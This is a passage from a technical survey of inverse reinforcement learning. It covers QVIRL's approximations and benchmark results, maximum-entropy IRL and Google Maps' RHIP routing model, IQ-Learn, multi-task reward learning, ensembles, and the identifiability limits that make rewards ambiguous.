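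Small errors can also build up. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) uses Clark's method to estimate how a rover's wheels would rest on uncertain ground. For a single maximum, the typical estimated standard deviation was within 1.4% of the truth. For many maxima combined along a path, the overall standard deviation was typically 3.5% too small with one kind of map and 6.1% too small with another. Errors in the covariances between the maxima caused most of the shortfall. QVIRL also calculates covariances between maxima, so its joint distribution over rewards may be slightly too narrow.

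### Averaging the softmax

The likelihood of a recorded action is a softmax of action values, and QVIRL has to average it over their joint distribution. No exact formula is known, so it uses an approximation from Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*:

p(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μₐ − μₐ′) / √(1 + (3/π²) β² dₐₐ′²)), with the sum over all actions a′

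Here dₐₐ′ is the standard deviation of the difference between the values of a and a′. The more uncertain this difference is, the closer the formula's probabilities for the actions are to equal.

Suppose two actions have mean values that differ by 1, and β is 2. With no uncertainty, the probability of choosing the better action is 0.88. If each value has an independent standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 0.75, compared with a true average of 0.73. If the two values instead have a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 0.86. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues checked the formula against random sampling for two actions and found it reasonably good, though less accurate at low correlations.

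Lu and colleagues did not work out how large the error can be. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) shows that the derivation introduces errors in several places, including where it replaces the average of a reciprocal with the reciprocal of an average. With three or more actions, the probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, they add up to 0.96 when β = 2 and the action values have means of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for the first and 0 for the other two. Lu and colleagues rescale the probabilities to fix this, but QVIRL's published formula omits that step.

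It may matter more that QVIRL uses the logarithm of the average likelihood, whereas the ELBO requires the average of the log likelihood. In the independent example above, the exact values would be −0.32 for QVIRL and −0.57 for the ELBO, so QVIRL penalises uncertainty less. This may offset variational inference's tendency to be overconfident.

It could also prevent QVIRL from becoming certain when it should. Suppose the demonstrator visits one state a thousand times and chooses the better of two actions 75% of the time. With β = 2, the exact likelihood puts the difference between their values at 0.55, give or take 0.04. QVIRL's likelihood term is about as high for a mean difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 1.4 as it is for this narrow estimate, because both predict 75%. The result then depends on the prior, and a broad prior will tend to favour the wider distribution.

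### The loss and its weights

QVIRL minimises the following loss:

Loss = −Σ ln p(a | s) + KL(q(r) ‖ p(r)), with the sum over recorded steps

In a small MDP with known transitions, the program calculates the KL term exactly for all states and actions together, and Bayes' rule determines the relative weight of the two terms.

In a continuous domain, QVIRL can evaluate the KL term only on a batch of states and actions, taken from the demonstrations and, if possible, from extra steps by the learner or another agent. It averages the KL term over the batch and multiplies the average by a weight λ, which the user must choose. This λ has a different purpose from AVRIL's, because QVIRL's rewards always follow from its action values, but it still affects the width of the posterior. Having to choose λ weakens the claim by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues that QVIRL, unlike AVRIL, has no such setting.

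By default, the continuous version also estimates the value of the next state from a single recorded transition, with the same drawbacks as in ValueWalk.

### Tests on 100 random gridworlds

The main test of the posterior used the 100 eight-by-eight gridworlds from the ValueWalk comparison. Each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random action, and the observer saw at most 25 steps. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues treated ValueWalk's 5,000 samples per gridworld as the correct posterior. They gave AVRIL an advantage by choosing the λ that best matched ValueWalk on ten other gridworlds.

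| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
| Log density of the true rewards | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
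| Return of the posterior-mean policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's 90% intervals missed nearly half the true rewards, while QVIRL's contained almost exactly 90%. But coverage alone is weak evidence of learning. The true rewards came from the prior, so the prior's own 90% intervals would also contain about 90% of them, without using the demonstrations. If the prior's stated spread of 3 is a standard deviation, its average log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's. Twenty-five steps evidently reveal little about most of the 64 rewards.

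The returns are better evidence that QVIRL learned something useful. They are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. Planning with QVIRL's mean reward function was almost as good as planning with ValueWalk's, but planning with AVRIL's was worse than acting at random. Yet AVRIL's predictions of the demonstrator's actions were almost as close to ValueWalk's as QVIRL's were. A method can therefore imitate fairly well and still infer rewards that are useless for planning.

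Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues also derived cautious policies, which maximise the average return over the worst 10% of cases in each method's own posterior. They scored these policies using ValueWalk's posterior. With QVIRL, caution raised the worst-case score only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the average from 106.4 to 89.6. With ValueWalk, it raised the worst-case score from 59.9 to 62.1. QVIRL appears to capture the middle of the posterior better than its tails, which a cautious learner needs.

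Caution did work in a simpler example, where only one cell had an unknown reward and that cell lay on a short cut to the goal. Under QVIRL's mean estimate, the short cut was worth 8.0 and the way round 5.2. When the learner subtracted two standard deviations from the reward, the short cut was worth 2.7, so the learner went round.

All these tests assumed the correct β. In a separate experiment, slightly underestimating β, which means assuming the demonstrator is more error-prone than it is, harmed QVIRL's predictions less than slightly overestimating it. With few demonstrations, underestimating β even gave the best predictions.

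### Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari

QVIRL also learned in domains where ValueWalk would be slow or impractical. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, whose state is described by eight numbers, has to land between two flags. In Highway, a car has to drive fast through traffic without crashing. QVIRL approached the demonstrator's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning or IQ-Learn (a leading method that returns a single estimate), and its results varied less between runs. All the methods reached the demonstrator's level with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in Highway. Each QVIRL run took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core, whereas the earlier ValueWalk experiments on control tasks took hours.

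For the Atari video games Pong and Space Invaders, the network's only input was stacks of four greyscale images, each 84 by 84 pixels. This is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw images. Each method was given 20 demonstrations, and the table shows the average game scores.

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | 597 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |
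| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |

The differences between QVIRL and IQ-Learn are within the margin of error. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on a graphics processor.

QVIRL also gave the actions in unseen demonstrations a much higher log likelihood than the other methods did. In Pong, it scored −2.09, compared with −12.43 for IQ-Learn. But QVIRL averaged over its uncertainty, while the other methods used single estimates, which score very poorly on this measure when they are confident and wrong. If these figures are averages per action, guessing equally among Pong's six actions would score −1.79, better than any of the methods.

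Pixels also make it harder to specify a prior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues built one from kernels that compare image patches, movement between frames and overall layout, and set the weights separately for each game. In Lunar Lander and Highway, training also adjusted the prior's spread and smoothness, using the same loss as for the posterior. This is convenient, but it lets the prior move towards the posterior instead of constraining it.

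### Requesting demonstrations

In the random gridworlds, learners could request up to 30 five-step demonstrations, choosing the starting cells they expected to reveal most about the rewards. QVIRL improved almost as fast as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, presumably because its uncertainty estimates no longer helped it choose useful starting cells.

In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one full demonstration and then requested ten-step segments. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested two rules for choosing them, one based on expected information about the reward and the other on the risk of a poor policy. Both rules worked much better than choosing at random. This suggests that QVIRL's uncertainty helps identify which states to ask about, even where nobody can compute the exact posterior. It doesn't show that the intervals have the right width, because a learner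 that doubled all its standard deviations might make much the same requests.

### Uncertainty without a reference posterior

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues measured the accuracy of QVIRL's reward posterior only in gridworlds, with known transitions and a KL term that covered every state. The continuous version uses an adjustable weight, batches of states and single-sample estimates of the next state's value, any of which could change the width of the posterior. The published results for Lunar Lander, Highway and Atari cover returns and predicted actions.

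An experimenter could check QVIRL's reward intervals without ValueWalk by drawing reward functions from the prior, training a demonstrator on each, and counting how often the intervals contained the true rewards. Training that many demonstrators would take a lot of computation, but it would test calibration directly in a continuous domain.

States without data are a harder problem. In a gridworld with known transitions, the posterior over the reward of a cell that the demonstrator never approached stays close to the prior. A neural network will still return a mean and standard deviation for a state it wasn't trained on, but nothing in the loss makes them resemble the prior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior "is trained only where data are provided" and recommend adding steps from outside the demonstrations. In a simulator, the learner can generate these steps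 itself. With hospital records, it can't try out treatments, so it would need records of other patients, and treatments that doctors never give would still be missing.

Even the active-learning test in Lunar Lander left this question open, because all 100 candidate starting states came from the demonstrator's own recorded flights.

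## Large-scale methods that return a single reward function

The largest applications of IRL estimate a single set of reward weights that fits the demonstrations, instead of a posterior. A program can find these weights by following a gradient, without exploring every plausible alternative. This allows the methods to handle much larger problems, although many of them still have to plan repeatedly.

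### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions:

p(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w)

Here f(path) lists the total of each feature along the path, w contains the reward weights, and Z(w) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible paths. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, meaning that it adds no further preferences between paths.

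A program fits the weights by gradient ascent on the log likelihood. The gradient is the demonstrator's average feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. In the mud example, the demonstrator crossed the mud on 62% of walks. The model predicts 30% with a penalty of 0.25, so the gradient lowers the penalty, and 80% with no penalty, so the gradient raises it. The search stops near 0.10, where the model also predicts 62%. If transitions are deterministic, every local maximum of the log likelihood is a global maximum.

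Each step still requires planning. A backward pass from the destination adds up the exponentials for all the paths from each state, which gives the action probabilities. A forward pass then calculates the expected number of visits to each state under the model. Once the feature totals match, the learner gets as much reward as the demonstrator under every reward function that is linear in the features. A learner that only needs to match the demonstrator in the same environment therefore doesn't need to identify which of these functions is the true one.

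The maximum-entropy model differs from the Boltzmann policy when paths branch more than once. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann policy splits the probability equally at each junction, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each.

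Ziebart and colleagues compared the models using trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. To save time, they considered only reasonably good routes. On 7,403 test trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven. The lowest-cost route under the Boltzmann model's weights matched 77.7%, and the fastest route matched 72.4%.

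### Planning on the world's roads

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, extended this approach to a graph with 200 million states and 110 million training trips. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. They reduced the computation in four ways:

1. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that a region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because training has to consider all reasonable routes for each trip.
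2. They compressed the graph by splitting junctions with many exits and merging segments that have only one exit. This made training 2.7 times faster and hardly changed the accuracy.
3. They started the backward pass from a better guess. The pass repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix of exponentiated rewards, a standard way of finding the matrix's main eigenvector. The usual starting point contains information only about the destination, which then spreads outwards one segment per step. Starting instead from the reward of the best route from every segment made training 16% faster.
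4. They limited detailed planning to the first H steps. Beyond that, the model follows the single best route, which a shortest-path algorithm finds cheaply.

Barnes and colleagues call the last method Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP). With an unlimited horizon it becomes maximum-entropy IRL, and with a horizon of 1 it becomes the Boltzmann model that Ramachandran and Amir used. A horizon of 10 gave the highest accuracy and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and planning only roughly further ahead.

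A limited horizon also avoids infinite sums. Suppose a driver can return to a junction by either of two loops, each with a reward of −0.5. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1.21, so the total weight of routes grows by a factor of 1.21 with each added lap, and Z(w) is infinite. With rewards of −1, the factor is 0.74 and the sum is finite. Maximum-entropy training became unstable when rewards came close to zero.

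### Where the accuracy came from

The final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. Worldwide, the share of driving trips that exactly matched the suggested route rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers, such as scooters, the gain was about 24%. Barnes describes both gains as global, but the paper's figures for two-wheelers come only from nine test cities.

The next table shows the percentage of exact matches for driving in those cities, where Google's hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7%.

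| Reward model | Boltzmann | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Neural network | 46.2 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| One weight per edge of the graph | 49.0 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| Neural network and edge weights | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The reward model mattered far more than the algorithm. RHIP leads by 0.2 percentage points in the last row, and Barnes and colleagues used a loose threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.122). RHIP's main advantage is that it trains faster.

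The edge weights, which make up most of the model's 360 million parameters, can also compensate for errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a high reward for it. This improves the suggested routes, but the reward reflects a mistake in the map as well as what drivers want.

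The trips came from people using Google Maps navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions. If so, the test favoured the old baseline, and the true improvement may be larger. Barnes reports that the model also improved routes in live experiments but gives no figures.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed research on route choice up to August 2026 in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They still list graph compression and better starting points among the ways to reduce repeated planning. They found strong evidence that route choice models can plan across whole networks, but limited evidence that they transfer to other networks or predict how people respond to real interventions. A model that fits current trips well may still predict poorly after a road closes.

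Google's system learns rewards instead of action values because one set of rewards works for all destinations. A full table of action values would need separate entries for each destination, making it 200 million times larger than a table of rewards. Google calculates the rewards once, stores them and uses an ordinary route-finding algorithm to answer each request.

### IQ-Learn

When the goal stays the same, learning action values is more practical. IQ-Learn trains one network, Q, and, like GenPQR, defines the value of a state as V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a). When the learner has only recorded demonstrations, the program maximises

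average of [Q(s, a) − V(s)] − λ × average of [Q(s, a) − γV(s′)]²

Both averages are over recorded steps, and s′ is the next state. The expression in the second pair of brackets is the implied reward for each step, so the user can calculate the rewards from the trained network.

The expression in the first pair of brackets is the log probability of the recorded action, as in behavioural cloning. Any information about the environment therefore comes from the penalty on large rewards. Kang shows that this penalty, not the data, determines which of the reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well the method returns.

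Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between tea and coffee, each choice leads back to the same situation, and the person picks tea 75% of the time. The choices show only that tea's reward is 1.10 higher than coffee's, so rewards of 1.10 for tea and 0 for coffee fit as well as 0.27 and −0.82. With a small λ, IQ-Learn returns 0.27 and −0.82 because these values make the average reward per choice zero.

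*IQ-Learn* reports a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. But adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation can't rule out an error of this kind. The constant matters if the agent can end the task, because positive rewards encourage the agent to continue and negative ones encourage it to stop. *LS-IQ* (2023) finds that IQ-Learn suffers from reward bias, and addresses it by changing how action values are converted to rewards.

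IQ-Learn works very well as an imitation method. A version that can also practise in the environment learned to control a simulated humanoid from one demonstration, scoring 5,227 against the demonstrator's 5,313. GAIL, which trains a policy and a reward-like classifier against each other, scored 233. According to the paper, IQ-Learn's learned rewards depend on the environment's transitions, which makes them hard to reuse elsewhere.

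Kang describes an alternative, GLADIUS, that requires the user to know the reward of one action in every state. It combines behavioural cloning with the Bellman equation for that action alone. A second network estimates the average value of the next state, which removes the bias caused by squaring single-sample estimates. Under these assumptions, the data determine the other rewards in the situations they cover.

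### Sharing patterns between demonstrators

Online services and transport planners may want to learn a separate reward function for each of many people. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that everyone acts in the same environment and that a few shared patterns describe their behaviour:

logitᵢ(s, a) = Wᵢ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + Wᵢₖφₖ(s, a)

The logit is the log of how much more often person i takes action a than a reference action. The k patterns, φ, are the same for everyone, and the weights, W, differ between people.

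Suppose that in some state, two patterns assign logits of 2 and −1 to going north rather than south. Someone who weights the patterns 0.7 and 0.3 then has a logit of 1.1 and goes north 75% of the time. The observer can predict this without having seen that person in the state, by learning the weights from the person's behaviour elsewhere and the patterns from other people who visited the state. However, if all those visitors had the same weights, their behaviour there would not be enough to distinguish the two patterns.

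The algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit the patterns and everyone's weights together, as a classification problem.
2. Convert each pattern into a reward function by regression on the recorded transitions. As in GenPQR, the user must fix the average reward in each state.
3. Add up the pattern rewards using each person's weights.

The computationally intensive second step runs about k times instead of once per person. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's shared prior also pooled information between tasks, but their method still had to plan for each task separately.

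Tran, Wan and colleagues prove that the error in the logits shrinks with the square root of the number of observations if the people who visit each state are varied enough. When the data cover all people and states evenly, their bound implies that the data required grow with the number of patterns, k, times the number of people or states, whichever is larger. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 128 people, 1,000 states and four patterns would require 4,000 units of data, compared with 128,000 if every combination of person and state were treated separately.

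These guarantees do not cover the fast algorithm, which omits the correction needed to convert logits into exact log probabilities. The correction differs for each person, so including it would bring back one calculation per person. Tran, Wan and colleagues compared versions with and without the correction and found little or no difference in the rewards.

The table shows results for 128 simulated demonstrators with 500 recorded decisions each. The correlations are with the true rewards in states that the demonstrator in question never visited.

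| Environment | Shared patterns | Separate GenPQR | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 13 times |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Recommendations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 4 times |

Doubling the number of demonstrators increased the running time by only about 16%. In another test, the recommender stopped offering users their favourite genre, which pushed them into unfamiliar states. For every extra 10% of time spent in these states, policies based on GenPQR and IQ-Learn lost about 17 points of normalised return, while policies based on shared patterns showed no clear loss.

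All the data were simulated, and the true rewards depended on four hidden preferences. This setup suits a method that looks for a few shared patterns, but real users may have tastes that nobody else in the data shares. The method also needs the new transition probabilities to predict behaviour in a changed environment.

### Comparison with posterior methods

| Method | Largest test | Planning during inference | Knowledge of transitions | Uncertainty about rewards |
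|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 1,000 states | Whenever the best policy changes | Full | Posterior samples |
| ValueWalk | Small control tasks | None | Full, or recorded steps | Posterior samples |
| QVIRL | Atari images | None | Full, or recorded steps | Approximate posterior |
| RHIP | 200 million road segments | At every training step | Full | None |
| IQ-Learn | Atari images, simulated humanoid | None | Recorded steps or practice | None |
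| Shared patterns | 128 demonstrators | About one regression per pattern | Recorded steps | None |

The Google system works at large scale even though it plans at every training step. Road networks are unusually easy to plan in, because turns have predictable results and each junction has few exits. On Atari games, QVIRL, which keeps a posterior, scored close to IQ-Learn, which does not, so giving up the posterior gains little there. The gap between the two kinds of method is much wider for problems with millions of goals and reward weights, since no one has tried a posterior method on them.

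Choosing good routes also doesn't require accurate probabilities. In the nine test cities, RHIP with edge weights alone matched more driving trips than RHIP with a linear reward, but it gave far too little probability to many of the routes people took. Its negative log likelihood was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the linear version.

### Ensembles of single estimates

An ensemble trains several copies of a model and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This needs no new theory, but training ten copies of Google's model would take 14 GPU-years. The disagreement also has to reflect actual uncertainty about the reward. In the mud example, ten gradient searches on the same 100 choices would all find a penalty of 0.10, which would wrongly suggest that there is no uncertainty.

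Bootstrapping, which gives each copy a random resample of the data, fixes the problem in this example. The estimated penalties would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, the same as the posterior's. Bootstrapping works here because enough choices would determine the penalty, so the only uncertainty comes from having too few of them.

An ensemble trained on resampled data underestimates uncertainty when several reward functions fit equally well. Suppose an observer sees 1,000 choices between tea and coffee and trains an ensemble of IQ-Learn models on resamples of them. Every model has the same penalty on large rewards, so they all put tea's reward near 0.27, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. A Bayesian observer whose prior gave each reward a standard deviation of 1 would still have a standard deviation of 0.71 for tea. More data would shrink the ensemble's standard deviation further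 but would hardly change the posterior.

A better ensemble would pull each copy towards a different reward function drawn from the prior, instead of towards zero. In this example, the standard deviation for tea would be about 0.79, close to the correct 0.71. But the designer would have to specify a prior, a difficulty that ensembles seem to avoid.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues included an ensemble of IQ-Learn models among their baselines to see whether it would offer the same benefits as QVIRL. But they compared only QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk's reward posterior, so their results don't show how far an ensemble's reward intervals would be from the correct ones.

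A bootstrapped ensemble could help a route planner identify roads with too few trips for a reliable estimate. But it is inadequate for a learner that has to avoid unfamiliar ground, because all the ensemble's members may agree on a reward that the demonstrations never determined.

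## Ambiguities that more computation does not remove

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that when two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, the demonstrations have the same distribution under both, so no method that uses only the demonstrations can separate them. This ambiguity remains even with better algorithms, which reduce the errors in a posterior that arise when a sampler hasn't mixed, a list is too coarse or a Gaussian can't represent two peaks. It also remains with more demonstrations, which reduce only the uncertainty that comes from seeing too few choices.

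### Reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged

The main source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives γΦ(s′) for entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Every action value in state s falls by Φ(s), so the differences between them, and therefore the Boltzmann policy, stay the same.

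In the earlier example with two states, A and B, staying in B gave a reward of 1, everything else gave 0, and γ was 0.9. The table shows the effect of shaping these rewards with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
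| Switch from B to A | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

The original agent gets a reward for being in B. The shaped one gets a reward for arriving there and a penalty for leaving. With either reward function, switching is better by 0.9 in A and staying is better by 1.9 in B, so the two agents behave identically. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping, provided the agent can't end the task.

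Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward remains unknown even when the complete policy is known. A ten-by-ten gridworld with four actions has 400 rewards, one for each action in each cell. The action probabilities in a cell add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 free, one for each cell. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, so the ambiguity isn't limited to small gridworlds.

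For a Boltzmann demonstrator with a known β, the only other change that leaves the policy the same is to move reward between the possible next states of an action without altering the action's average reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that neither change affects how any two policies compare in the same environment, so an observer with the right model and unlimited data can rank every policy correctly without knowing the reward function.

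The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps the buttons in A, so that "switch" leaves the agent where it is and "stay" takes it to B. A learner that recorded the shaped reward as 9 for pressing "switch" in A would press it forever, expecting a return of 90 but earning nothing under the original reward function.

### Two discount factors or two environments

Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of demonstrations can settle the question. They consider agents that value randomness as well as reward. If two such agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or live in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward function up to a constant. The exact condition concerns this equation, where the tildes mark the second agent's discount factor and transition probabilities:

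w(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′), for every state s and action a

The left side is a change to the reward that would not affect the first agent's behaviour, and the right side is one that would not affect the second's. The equation always has solutions in which w and w̃ are constants. If it has no solution in which both vary between states, the pair of problems is "value-distinguishing" and the result holds.

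The same algebra works for Boltzmann demonstrators. In the example with A and B, let β be 1. At γ = 0.9, the demonstrator switches from A 71% of the time under either reward function. At γ = 0.5, it would switch 62% of the time under the original reward and 99% under the shaped one, so an observer could tell the two reward functions apart after a few choices. At γ = 0.89, the probabilities would be 70.9% and 72.9%, and the observer would need about 2,000 choices. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

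They tested the result on a random problem with ten states and five actions, using exact policies to avoid sampling error. With one policy, at γ = 0.95, the program reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but found the wrong rewards. When they added a second policy, at γ = 0.25, it recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

### Separating the reward from the planning method

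All these results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that produces a policy for any reward function. The observer has to infer both.

Suppose the observer knows the complete policy of an agent that always walks to a northern goal. Each row of this table explains the policy perfectly.

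| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 at the northern goal | Find the best route |
| −1 at the northern goal | Find the worst route |
| 0 everywhere | Walk to the northern goal whatever the rewards are |
| 1 for each action the agent takes, 0 for the others | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |

For any reward function, some planner would produce this policy. Watching the agent in more environments need not help, because an unknown planner could turn the same reward function into whatever behavior is observed in each one.

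Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to resolve the ambiguity. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function. A planner that ignores the rewards needs only a fixed number of bits more than "find the best route", because its program can include the route-finding planner, use it to work out the walk, and then set the reward to zero. The same thing happened when Orseau and colleagues considered describing an agent as a device. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code.

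Mindermann and Armstrong prove that these odd explanations are within a constant of the shortest possible length, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, without proof, that any explanation people would accept is longer. Such an explanation would have to specify human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

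A constant number of bits can still matter. If the reversed explanation were ten bits longer, a prior that halves with every extra bit would favour the sensible one by 1,024 to 1. But the reversed explanation might be the shorter one in another programming language. The theory does not determine which language to use, and no amount of data would change the odds.

Choosing the wrong reward function could greatly reduce the return. Suppose returns under some reward function range from −10 to 10. If the rewards were reversed, a policy that earns 2 would earn −2, which is 12 less than the best possible return of 10. Every policy loses at least 10 in this way under one of the two reward functions, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this bound of half the largest loss holds in general, and both reward functions are compatible with the observed behaviour.

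### Where the posterior repeats the prior

A joint prior on policies and rewards doesn't avoid the problem. If two explanations give every possible demonstration the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. An observer who starts 99% sure that the agent seeks its goal, rather than avoiding what it values, will still be 99% sure after watching a million steps.

The prior's influence can also look like learning. In the earlier example, a person chose tea over coffee 75% of the time, from which an observer can learn only that β times the difference in reward is 1.10. Suppose the observer considers β = 1 and β = 10 equally likely and gives the difference a uniform prior between 0 and 2. After many choices, the posterior favours β = 1 by about 10 to 1, and more choices would not change those odds. Yet both values of β fit the choices perfectly. The posterior favours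 β = 1 because β = 10 spreads the prior over a range of products ten times wider, making it a tenth as dense near 1.10.

Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of ambiguity in an earlier study of agents choosing between restaurants. That study inferred preferences together with one of six planners, some of which modeled agents easily tempted by a nearby doughnut shop. In one result, either the agent's choices were very noisy or it was naive about its future temptations. The data could rule out combinations of rewards and planners but couldn't determine the rewards separately.

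### Stating and testing assumptions

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient.

An observer can state such assumptions openly, and data can contradict some of them. Suppose the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state. In the ten-by-ten gridworld, 100 unknown state values then have to fit the 300 numbers in the policy. Cao and colleagues give an exact test for whether any state-only reward function fits, and many policies would fail it.

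An observer can also calibrate the planner on tasks with known goals. For example, the observer could pay volunteers to walk to a marked cell and estimate β from how often they go the wrong way. This still assumes that the volunteers want the money and that they plan in the same way when pursuing their own goals. These assumptions are narrower and easier to defend than a broad assumption about human rationality.

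Fixing the average reward in each state, as GenPQR does, always produces a single answer, even when the model of the demonstrator is wrong, so the error can go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that the result may then not be the demonstrator's own reward function.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes about the demonstrator still let an observer rank all policies correctly. A mistake is harmless in this way only if it has the same effect as a change to the reward that preserves the ranking. For the Boltzmann model, the only such change that also affects behaviour is multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. Using the wrong value of β has the same effect as this scaling, so it is the only harmless mistake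 for that model.

A wrong β can cause errors when the observer already knows some of the rewards. In the mud example, the goal is worth 1 and the true penalty for mud is 0.10. Suppose an observer assumes β = 10 and γ = 0.9 and sees many choices between the straight path and the detour.

| True demonstrator | Goes straight | Inferred penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 62% | 0.10 |
| β = 5 | 56% | 0.13 |
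| β = 20 | 73% | 0.05 |
| γ = 0.8 | 74% | 0.04 |

If the observer also had to infer the goal's reward, and had enough data to do so, the demonstrator with β = 20 would appear to value the goal at 2 and mud at −0.2, which would rank policies correctly. With the goal fixed at 1, the observer instead explains the demonstrator's greater reliability by inferring a smaller penalty for mud. The demonstrator with γ = 0.8 is only impatient, but appears not to mind mud. In both cases, a learner using the inferred penalty would walk through the three muddy cells in the earlier example and lose 0.13.

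Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of such errors. The ordinary distance between two reward functions can be large even when they rank policies identically, for example when one doubles every reward in the other. It can also be small when the rankings are opposite, if the rewards are very small and one function reverses their signs. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the effects of shaping and scale before comparing reward functions, which gives a distance from 0 to 1 that is 0 only when the rankings agree. They conclude that very mild mistakes about the demonstrator can lead to very large errors in the reward.

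Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but prove that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, a unique best-fitting reward function, usually fails in practice. The two results are compatible. In the mud example, a single unknown penalty has a unique best fit, so improving the model of the demonstrator steadily improves the estimate. If every action in every cell has its own unknown reward, that improvement is not guaranteed.

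### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

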